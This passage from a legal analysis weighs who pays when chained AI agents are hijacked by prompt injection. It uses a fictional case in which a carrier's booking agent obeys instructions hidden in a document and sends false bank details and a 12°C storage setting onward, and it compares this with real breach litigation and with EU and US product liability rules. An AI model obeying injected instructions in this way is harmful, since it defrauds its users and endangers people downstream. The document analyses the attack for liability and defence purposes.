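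In January 2026, a federal judge in California consolidated 13 class actions over the Salesforce thefts (Daily Journal, *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California*, 2026). Salesforce asked the court in May to dismiss the case, and the docket listed a hearing for 29 October (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, 2026). A ruling on thefts that relied on deceiving employees would only partly help predict what Salesloft owes for stolen tokens.

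The companies that lost data through Drift do not appear to have brought a major public claim against Salesloft, but that doesn't show Salesloft was careful. The companies may have settled privately, or their contracts may limit what they could win to less than a lawsuit would cost. Those whose own customers are angry also have reasons not to describe their security in court.

Suing late is also harder because the product that failed may have been retired. In March 2026, the company formed by Salesloft's merger announced that it would gradually retire Drift, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). Retiring a product doesn't end its maker's liability, but it makes the failure harder to reproduce, so a claimant should ask for the old software and configuration early.

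### Customers that sued their supplier

No judge has ruled on what Salesloft owes its customers, so the dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike is a better guide to contract claims. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software, crashing more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500m, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

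Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped liability and excluded indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to keep any award below $10m, under 2% of Delta's claimed loss. Delta therefore sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024 on grounds to which those limits might not apply. It accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care. It also alleged computer trespass, because it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and CrowdStrike had installed the faulty one anyway.

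Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims proceed on 16 May 2025. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She also let Delta pursue part of its fraud claim, over a promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim.

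The economic loss rule was CrowdStrike's main defence besides the contract. The gross negligence claim survived, although CRN reports that Delta's general arguments against applying the rule did not persuade Ellerbe.

News outlets disagreed about how much of the lawsuit survived. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reported that most of it could move forward, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* wrote that the judge had dismissed most of it. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the contract's liability cap applies. If Delta proves gross negligence, it has a good argument against the cap, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. The case appears to be unresolved.

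Delta's conduct could reduce its award even if it wins. Many US airlines were recovering by the next day, while Delta's disruption lasted about five days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help, and CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit against the airline. A court could hold CrowdStrike responsible for the first day's cancellations and Delta for many of the later ones. The US Department of Transportation investigated the slow recovery and later closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

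Delta's passengers had more success suing the airline than suing CrowdStrike, the supplier that caused the outage. In June 2025, a federal court in Texas dismissed passengers' claims against CrowdStrike (2025) because a federal statute bars most state-law claims related to airline services. A judge in Atlanta let some passengers sue Delta for refunds, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). In January 2026, the judge revived some claims that the court had dismissed earlier. The statute concerns only airlines, so it would not block a claim by the shopper in the fictional case.

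Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant concerns an impostor's deception rather than a defective product. Cognizant ran the help desk that reset passwords for Clorox's employees. Clorox says that in August 2023 the impostor phoned the help desk several times, and that staff handed over passwords and reset extra login checks without verifying the caller's identity. The attack that followed disrupted production and shipping. Clorox sued in a California state court in July 2025 for about $380m, most of it for lost business. Its claims include breach of contract and gross negligence.

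Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, not to run its cybersecurity, and that Clorox's own defences were inept. No court appears to have ruled on the claims. Clorox's strongest point is its allegation that it had given Cognizant a written procedure for checking callers, because a judge can compare a recorded call with a procedure far more easily than decide what "reasonable security" required. The grocer would have the same advantage if the carrier had promised in writing that its booking agent would never send new bank details.

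### Claimants with no contract

A claimant without a contract has no contractual promise to enforce, but a liability cap doesn't normally bind it either. The banks that sued Target for negligence after a 2013 breach were in this position. Intruders had stolen login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor for Target, and used them to enter Target's network and take about 40 million card numbers. Banks had to replace cards and refund fraudulent purchases.

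In December 2014, a federal judge in Minnesota let the banks' main negligence claim against Target proceed, although their losses were purely financial. The judge relied on allegations that Target had made the theft easier by switching off a security feature and ignoring warnings. The banks also had a claim under a Minnesota statute that makes companies pay for certain breaches of card data.

Target settled before any final ruling on its liability, agreeing to pay up to $67m to banks that issued Visa cards and later about $39m to other card issuers. Trade groups for banks and credit unions had estimated the cost of replacing cards alone at more than $200m. The settlements therefore covered at most about half of that estimate, and a smaller share of total losses including fraud.

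The money came from Target, the company in the middle, although the attack began at Fazio, a small contractor that could never have covered such losses. The fictional grocer is in a similar position to Target because its agent received the harm and passed it on. If the carrier is small and the grocer is rich, the warehouse has a practical reason to focus on the grocer, even if the carrier was more careless.

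The litigation over MOVEit shows how many companies can stand between a software supplier and the people harmed by a flaw in its product. In May 2023, the criminal group Clop began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer product, that its maker, Progress Software, had not known about. The attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 67 million people, according to RICentral's *Federal court says MOVEit data security breach MDL can move forward* (2025). Some of these organisations had never bought the product. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, lost data about its retirees because a contractor used MOVEit.

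Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Massachusetts, handles the combined lawsuits. In the summer of 2025, she allowed negligence and other claims to proceed against Progress and four groups of companies that had used MOVEit (Grande, 2025, *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*). The MOVEit users were both victims of the flaw and defendants. The grocer should expect the same treatment, since being attacked doesn't excuse a company for failing to protect other people's data or goods.

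Burroughs later dismissed every suit filed before 15 August 2023, when Clop published the data. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) explains that those claimants could not plausibly connect their harm to the breach. Suing quickly can therefore be a mistake if the loss has not yet happened. The warehouse would not have this problem because its stock had already spoiled.

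Other courts have also let people sue suppliers they never dealt with:

- **PowerSchool.** A breach of this school software in 2024 exposed data on nearly 50 million students and teachers. In March 2026, a federal judge in California let students and teachers pursue negligence claims against Movate, a contractor of PowerSchool, and let one group of school districts pursue some claims too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). A claim by the warehouse against the carrier's vendor would have a similar structure.
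- **Snowflake.** Criminals took data from at least 165 customers of this cloud company. Snowflake mostly failed to get claims by financial institutions and by Los Angeles families dismissed, as Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports. The thieves had used stolen passwords on accounts without a second login check, which customers could have switched on and Snowflake could have required.
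- **Accellion.** In October 2024, a federal court in California found it plausible that this maker of file transfer software owed a duty of care to the people whose data its customers sent, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024). The court later limited the class action to nominal damages, a token sum, and refused to widen it when the claimants brought a new damages expert, as Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports.

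Accellion shows that an early victory does not guarantee later success. A court can accept that a supplier owed strangers a duty and still find that a large group cannot prove its losses together. The warehouse would be better placed than most people in these data cases, because spoiled food with an invoice is easier to value than a leaked address.

### What regulators and investors achieved

The attack on SolarWinds led to prominent cases in which affected customers received no money. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds product for managing networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

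The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but kept a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and can't bring it again, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent. The case did not address whether SolarWinds had been careless towards its customers.

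SolarWinds' investors had sued separately and settled for $26m. CrowdStrike's investors also sued, but a judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 because they had not shown that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). Investors have to prove that a company made misleading statements, so an agent vendor takes a bigger risk by advertising its agents as immune to prompt injection than by describing their limits.

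Regulators also pursued companies that had themselves been harmed. In October 2024, four technology companies affected by the SolarWinds attack agreed to pay the SEC a total of nearly $7m to settle accusations that they had played down its effects on them. Target paid $18.5m to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia over its data breach. Such payments may deter carelessness, but they rarely compensate a business in the warehouse's position.

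### The cases compared

| Case | Contract between the parties? | Did a cap hold? | Was financial loss recoverable? | Did the victim's own security count against it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: people in AppFolio's data against Salesloft | Apparently not | No known cap on their claims | Undecided | Unlikely, as they controlled no system | No known ruling on liability |
| Delta against CrowdStrike | Yes | Undecided | Possibly, through gross negligence or trespass | CrowdStrike argues that it should | Early ruling |
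| Clorox against Cognizant | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | Cognizant argues that it should | Apparently undecided |
| MOVEit: individuals against Progress and its users | Usually not with Progress | Undecided | Negligence claims may proceed | Not for individuals | Early rulings |
| Banks against Target | No direct one | No ruling | Partly, through settlements | Not a major issue | Settled |
| SEC against SolarWinds | No | Not relevant | The SEC sought penalties, not customers' losses | Not relevant | Dropped in 2025 |
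| Investors against SolarWinds | Not for services | Not relevant | Partly, through a settlement | Not relevant | Settled for $26m |

None of these cases has produced a final ruling that overrode a liability cap, so the grocer should expect its contract to decide most of its claim against the carrier. Because the contract caps liability at $1m and excludes lost business, the grocer would recover $0.9m of its $2.4m loss. To win the other $1.5m, it would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness, probably something close to what Delta alleges, such as that the carrier released a new version of its booking agent without any testing.

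The warehouse's claim against the carrier would have a good chance of surviving an early motion to dismiss. The banks that sued Target got past that stage with purely financial losses, and the warehouse also has spoiled stock. Whether it would win a final judgment is harder to predict, because most defendants in these cases have settled or not yet reached trial. A settlement would probably depend on whether the carrier's internal messages showed that it had ignored a warning.

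The victim's own security matters most when the victim is a business that controlled part of what failed. CrowdStrike and Cognizant each blame their own business customer, but nobody can plausibly blame a retiree for a flaw in MOVEit. The warehouse is like those business customers because it decided what its storage agent could do.

### How far the comparison with suppliers holds

The Drift breach is the closest precedent for how harm spreads between connected companies. One poorly secured company held access to hundreds of others, whose systems accepted its credentials as genuine. But Drift's AI played no known part in the theft, and the thieves could have done the same with tokens from an ordinary calendar app. The case helps predict who will be held responsible for a badly protected connection, but offers little guidance on responsibility for what an agent decides to write.

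Clorox's account of the help desk is a closer comparison for a deceived agent. A worker with real authority allegedly followed instructions from someone who had none, which is also what happens in a prompt injection. In the fictional case this happened twice, first when the carrier's agent obeyed the document and then when the grocer's agent obeyed the carrier's agent. The warehouse could use the comparison against the grocer, whose agent changed something important without checking who had the authority to ask for it.

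The comparison with AI agents is weakest on testing. Delta's point about testing on a single machine is strong because CrowdStrike sent the same faulty update to its customers, and an engineer can still load it onto a computer and watch the computer crash. An agent can respond differently to the same document from run to run, so one clean test is weak evidence of how it will behave the next time.

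Suppose the carrier's agent obeys a certain kind of document once in every 1,000 runs, and that each run is independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* test runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is only about 10% for 100 runs and reaches 50% at about 693. A claimant who must show that testing would probably have revealed the flaw would need to persuade the court that a careful company would have run roughly 700 such tests. It would often be easier to argue that the agent should never have had permission to send bank details.

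The evidence also differs between software updates and agents' messages. Copies of an update usually survive on many computers, so the supplier cannot easily dispute what it sent. But an agent's message may exist only in two companies' logs, and the vendor may since have replaced the model that wrote it.

Customers could also find it harder to sue together if a hijacked agent sent each of them a different message, because the carrier could argue that each message was a separate incident. The panel that refused to combine the Salesforce lawsuits saw separate attacks on separate employees, whereas MOVEit's victims could all trace their losses to one flaw. The customers would do better to base their claims on something they had in common, such as an unsafe default setting chosen by the agent's vendor.

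The receiving company also plays a more active part when agents are involved. The grocer's agent read the false bank details and acted on them under permissions the grocer had chosen, whereas Delta's computers could not evaluate the update before they crashed, and Salesforce accounts opened automatically for anyone with a valid token. The carrier can therefore argue that the grocer should have checked the details, an argument CrowdStrike and Salesloft lacked. Courts may turn to the rulings on email fraud to decide how much checking the grocer should have done.

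Finally, a supplier can often stop a failure from one place. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift's access to customers' Salesforce accounts within a day of the first warning. Once the grocer's agent has passed a false temperature to the warehouse, the carrier can't stop the error by revoking a token, and it may not know that the warehouse exists. A court that follows the supplier cases would probably ask how fast the carrier disconnected its agent and warned its customers. It would also have to ask whether the grocer passed the warning on, because only the grocer knew where its agent had sent the temperature.

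## Product liability claims

Product liability claims usually don't require proof that a maker was careless. That could help the shopper in the fictional case, who fell ill from food stored at 12°C and can't find out how carefully anyone built the agents. In the European Union, the shopper is the only one of the three victims who can bring such a claim.

### Who can claim in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Article 5 gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The grocer and the warehouse therefore have no claim of their own under the directive.

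Article 6 limits compensable harm to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes, even in part. A self-employed caterer could claim for damage to a van that the family also uses, but not for spoiled ingredients or a corrupted customer list. Purely financial loss, such as the grocer's $0.6m in false payments, does not trigger liability by itself. The shopper can still recover financial losses that result from the illness, such as medical bills and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it.

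A company can use the directive indirectly, because Article 5 also covers anyone who takes over an injured person's right to compensation. If the grocer compensated the shopper and took over the claim, it could seek the $20,000 from the agents' makers.

The shopper might prefer to sue over the food, which is also a product. But under Article 11, the food's producer is not liable if it proves that the food was probably sound when it left the producer. The grocer is normally only a distributor. Under Article 8, a distributor is liable if the shopper asks it to name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU and it fails to do so within a month. The grocer can avoid this liability by taking the name from an invoice. The shopper would have a much better claim if the food carried the grocer's own brand, because the grocer would then count as its manufacturer. The directive also leaves claims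 in contract and negligence intact, so the shopper can combine them with a claim over the agents.

### The agent as a product

Article 4 defines software as a product. According to the directive's preamble, this includes AI systems, however they are supplied, so the directive covers an agent that customers reach only online, although the Cyber Resilience Act usually excludes it. A company is an agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent, even for its own use, has it designed or puts its own name on it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

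The shopper could consider these defendants:

| Company | Probable position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Carrier's vendor | Manufacturer of the booking agent |
| Grocer's vendor | Manufacturer of the purchasing agent |
| Maker of the warehouse's storage agent | Manufacturer of the agent that changed the temperature |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component, liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
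| Carrier, grocer and warehouse | Not liable merely for running an agent, but possibly manufacturers if they built, commissioned or branded it |
| Protocol body | Not liable for publishing a specification |

The protocol body is not liable because the directive does not treat information as a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds a flawed open-source kit into an agent it sells, the vendor is liable for the flaw, not the volunteers who made the kit.

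If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the shopper can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A vendor that sells directly over the internet may have neither, and the shopper would then have to pursue it abroad.

The rule on information also gives the carrier's vendor a defence, because its booking agent only sent text. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed bad health advice. The article told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and one reader suffered a skin reaction. The shopper can reply that the newspaper's reader had a chance to doubt the advice, while no person read the storage temperature before the software acted on it. This reply seems sound, but it is strongest against the maker of the storage agent, whose product warmed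 the room.

### Showing that an agent was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so the shopper doesn't need to have known that an agent was involved.

A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. The grocer's vendor built the purchasing agent to exchange messages with other companies' agents, so the vendor can't defend the agent by showing that it behaved well on its own. The court also has to consider any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The court must consider cybersecurity requirements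 relevant to safety as well, and a vulnerability can be enough to make a product defective.

The vendors will answer that no known method makes a language model immune to prompt injection, so nobody is entitled to expect immunity. That is a fair point about the model, but people can expect software that controls a cold room to block a setting of 12°C for chilled food, and an ordinary fixed limit would have blocked it. The maker of the storage agent is therefore in the weakest position. The vendor of a general-purpose purchasing agent can more plausibly argue that it had no reason to build knowledge of food into its product.

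Article 11 offers manufacturers a "development risk" defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It would hardly help here, because researchers had published warnings about prompt injection for years. The defence does not cover a known defect, even if nobody has learned to fix it.

A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after it supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a hosted agent may be the whole time it is in use. A manufacturer can still defend itself if it offered a safety update and the agent's owner didn't install it.

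### Evidence the shopper can demand

The shopper has to prove the defect, the illness and the link between them, but starts with little more than a receipt and a doctor's report. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the food authorities had issued a warning about the warehouse's stock, that might make the shopper's claim plausible. The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require a vendor to present technical records in a form people can understand.

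This is a large change in countries with little disclosure, such as Germany. But Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the shopper sues only the vendors, the directive does not require the carrier, the grocer or the warehouse to produce their logs, even though they may hold most of them.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the shopper can't prove. It presumes a defect in any of these situations:

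- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires. A vendor that no longer has its logs may argue that they were not at its disposal.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble includes missing logging functions if the law requires them, which the AI Act does not yet do.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. A cold room that warms itself to 12°C looks like one, although the maker would say that the storage agent correctly carried out an instruction.

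If the shopper establishes a defect and the illness is of a kind that defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. Food poisoning is a typical result of a faulty storage control but not of faulty booking software.

The most useful presumption for AI is in Article 10(4). It applies if the shopper shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, but proving it would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. Under the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or how its workings make proof harder, to show this difficulty. The presumption could decide the case in countries such as Germany, where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. The defendant can rebut every presumption, for instance by proving that a warehouse employee set the temperature by hand.

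Under Article 16, the shopper has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. This helps someone who learns months later that an agent ran the cold room. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product first reached the market.

### The attacker's part and the other companies' part

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the harm, so the manufacturer can't use the attacker's crime as a superseding cause. The preamble gives the exploitation of a security vulnerability as an example. The shopper still has to prove that the product was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove that by itself. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, for example by eating food that plainly smelled bad.

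Article 12 makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same harm. The shopper could collect the whole $20,000 from the maker of the storage agent, even if the carrier's vendor was also responsible. Under Article 14, the company that paid can then seek money from the others according to national law. Article 12 makes an exception for small software companies. A manufacturer that builds such a company's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company, though the agreement affects only the two of them.

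Article 15 forbids contract terms and national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If thousands of shoppers fell ill, the $0.25m cap in the vendor's contract with the carrier would not limit what the vendor owed them. A vendor that bases its prices on the caps in its contracts could badly underestimate this risk.

### Agents chosen while the work is under way

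A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if integrating it into the product, or connecting it to the product, was within the manufacturer's control. If the carrier's booking agent counts as such a component of the purchasing agent, the grocer's vendor is liable for defects in the booking agent as well as in its own product.

The definition of a component is broad enough to include a connected digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as a carrier's service that a purchasing agent needs to book a truck. The difficulty is showing the manufacturer's control, because Article 4 requires the manufacturer to make the connection itself or to authorise or consent to it. The EU directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service.

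Support for A2A looks like a technical possibility of this kind. If the grocer itself connected its purchasing agent to the carrier, the booking agent would probably not be a component within the vendor's control. It probably would be if the vendor presented the carrier's booking service as part of its own product.

The hardest case is a purchasing agent that picks a carrier from a public directory. The vendor can argue that it had never heard of the carrier and so did not consent to the connection. The shopper can reply that consent matters only when an outsider makes the connection, and here the vendor's own software made it, possibly on the vendor's servers. The preamble's narrow view of consent favours the vendor. But a vendor that sells an agent for its ability to find partners has done more than allow outside connections, and a court that gave weight to the directive's aim of protecting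 people could well side with the shopper.

If the booking agent is not a component, the shopper can still sue the carrier's vendor as the manufacturer of a separate product. The shopper can also argue that the purchasing agent was defective because it relied too readily on unfamiliar agents. Whether a chosen agent counts as a component matters most when its maker is bankrupt, unknown or out of reach, because the shopper then needs to hold a second company liable for the same defect.

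### Where and when the directive applies

The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. No court could therefore have applied the new rules by early December 2026.

An agent that reached the market earlier stays under the old law, but a later update may bring it under the new one, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new. A modification is generally substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and increases or alters the danger. An update that lets the booking agent send instructions about bank accounts and food storage might qualify, while one that only corrects spelling would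 not.

The 27 member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

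Germany has since become at least the fourth country to finish. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, and that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Sweden will be late even if its bill passes as planned. A parliamentary committee backed the bill on 19 November, and it would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

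If a country misses the deadline, the shopper can be worse off, because they would have to rely on the old national law. A person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret the national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it.

Member states may not make their laws stricter or milder than the directive except where it allows this, but Reed Smith found differences. Finland doesn't allow the development risk defence, an exclusion the directive permits. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, and the directive does not expressly permit that. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to increase the number of claims, partly because it covers software and property damage of any amount.

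### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

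The warehouse probably lost more from the withdrawal than the shopper did, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't help companies. But its loss was limited. Even without the withdrawal, the warehouse would have had to prove that the carrier was at fault, and the disclosure rules would probably not have covered a booking agent.

Members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to bring the proposal back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation.

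A better argument for a new law concerns testing. A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive may therefore not cover harm caused by a model that its developer is still testing, and it might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also lists responsibility for harm before commercial release among the questions that have intensified the debate.

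### What US product liability law covers

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and companies can use it too. The main limit is the type of loss. The claimant must have suffered an injury or damage to property other than the defective product itself, which excludes most purely financial losses. If US courts treated the agents as defective products, the victims could recover roughly the following:

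| Loss | EU directive | US product liability law |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer's false payments ($0.6m) | No | Generally no |
| Grocer's lost business ($1.5m) | No | Generally no |
| Grocer's investigation and notices ($0.3m) | No | Generally no |
| Warehouse's spoiled stock ($0.4m) | No | Yes |
| Warehouse's lost business ($0.5m) | No | Perhaps the $0.2m that resulted from the spoiled stock |
| Shopper's illness ($20,000) | Yes | Yes |

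Suing the grocer is easier for the shopper than suing over software. Most US states hold a business that sells defective food strictly liable for the illness it causes, so the shopper can usually sue the grocer without mentioning agents. The grocer would then have to decide whether to pursue the companies behind the agents.

A product liability claim would let the warehouse avoid the question of whether the carrier's vendor owed it a duty of care, which is uncertain in New York. In *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), the state's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of the defective car that hit him, although he had neither bought nor used the car. If the booking agent is a product, the warehouse may be in a similar position.

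### Design defects and missing warnings

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. It would rarely explain a prompt injection, since the agent usually runs as its maker built it. Claimants would rely on the other two kinds, design defects and failure to warn.

A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The warehouse could argue that the carrier's vendor should have separated the software that reads outside documents from the software that writes to customers, and that the maker of the storage agent should have included a fixed temperature limit. The makers would reply that such restrictions make agents less useful. Courts weigh the drawbacks of an alternative design against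 the harm it would prevent, much as they do in negligence cases, so a "strict" liability claim over a design often requires nearly as much proof as a negligence claim.

California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Few consumers have settled expectations about agents that negotiate with each other, so the second test seems more likely to apply.

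A failure to warn makes a product defective if reasonable warnings or instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The carrier's vendor could have written: "This agent may obey instructions hidden in documents. Do not let it send payment or storage details without approval." The claimant must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome. A carrier that had ignored public advice about prompt injection might have ignored the vendor's warning too. Under the *Restatement*, a warning generally does not replace a reasonable safer design, and the EU directive's preamble takes the same position.

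### Whether US courts treat AI software as a product

The *Restatement* defines a product mainly as a tangible object distributed commercially. It also includes other items that are distributed and used in a similar way, but it excludes services. Courts have long disagreed over how software fits this definition.

The other obstacle, as in Europe, is that information may not count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm that estimated the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was not distributed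 commercially and it offered information and recommendations to judges.

A May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more favourable to claimants. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT have also alleged design defects and failure to warn.

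*Garcia* is one trial judge's early decision and doesn't settle the law even in Florida, but it suggests how the warehouse should word its complaint. If the warehouse complained that the number 12 was wrong, the vendor would argue that the claim is about information. A complaint that the booking agent let text from outside documents become instructions to customers would be about the agent's design. The method of sale also matters, because an agent that a vendor sells unchanged to hundreds of carriers looks more like a product, while one that its engineers built inside a single customer's organisation looks more like a service.

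### Component parts and agents that choose each other

Under the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is not liable merely because another company built the part into a dangerous product. The *Restatement* makes the supplier liable if the part was itself defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

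The doctrine gives model developers a fairly good defence. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model can say that the agent's vendor decided what to connect it to. A developer that sends engineers to help design the agent has a weaker defence. In *Garcia*, the judge let the family proceed against Google as an alleged component maker because they claimed that Google had helped integrate its model into the app.

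Srinivasan argues that the doctrine fails when agents choose each other, because it assumes that someone has fixed the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the coordinating agent "assembled" a product when the agent combined the parts during the task and the developer never specified them. If the harm arises from the agents' interaction and no single agent was defective, the claimant may have no one to hold liable.

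A claimant often doesn't need to show that the agents together form a single product, because each agent can be a complete product with its own defects. Its maker has to design it for the conditions in which people will foreseeably use it. For a purchasing agent, these include false messages from agents unknown to its maker. Even if the maker didn't choose the other agent, it decided how its own agent selects partners, how much it trusts them and what it can do at their request. Those design decisions were fixed when the agent was sold.

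This reply works well in the fictional case, where the booking and storage agents both had weaknesses their makers could have reduced. It works less well if every agent behaved sensibly and only the combination was harmful. Then Srinivasan's objection holds, and a court would have to stretch the law or leave the loss with the victim.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume the developer of the coordinating agent primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give the shopper a defendant who is relatively easy to identify. But in the fictional case, the presumption could fall on the grocer's vendor even though the attack entered through the carrier's agent, so a lot would depend on how easily a developer could rebut it. Srinivasan also wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, including who built the agent that acted, because the grocer's vendor would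 struggle to rebut the presumption without one.

### Bills in Congress and the states

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products under federal law. It would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, and it would restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill has not become law, and its prospects are uncertain because the White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules.

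A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass that year, came closer to covering harm to third parties. It would have made developers of certain large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who had not used the model, if a human who acted as the model did would have committed a tort. California's AB 316, which is in force, does not make an agent a product.

None of these measures addresses agents that choose each other. Even under the AI LEAD Act, a court would have to decide which of several connected agents was defective.

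## Dividing the loss among several responsible companies, and insuring it

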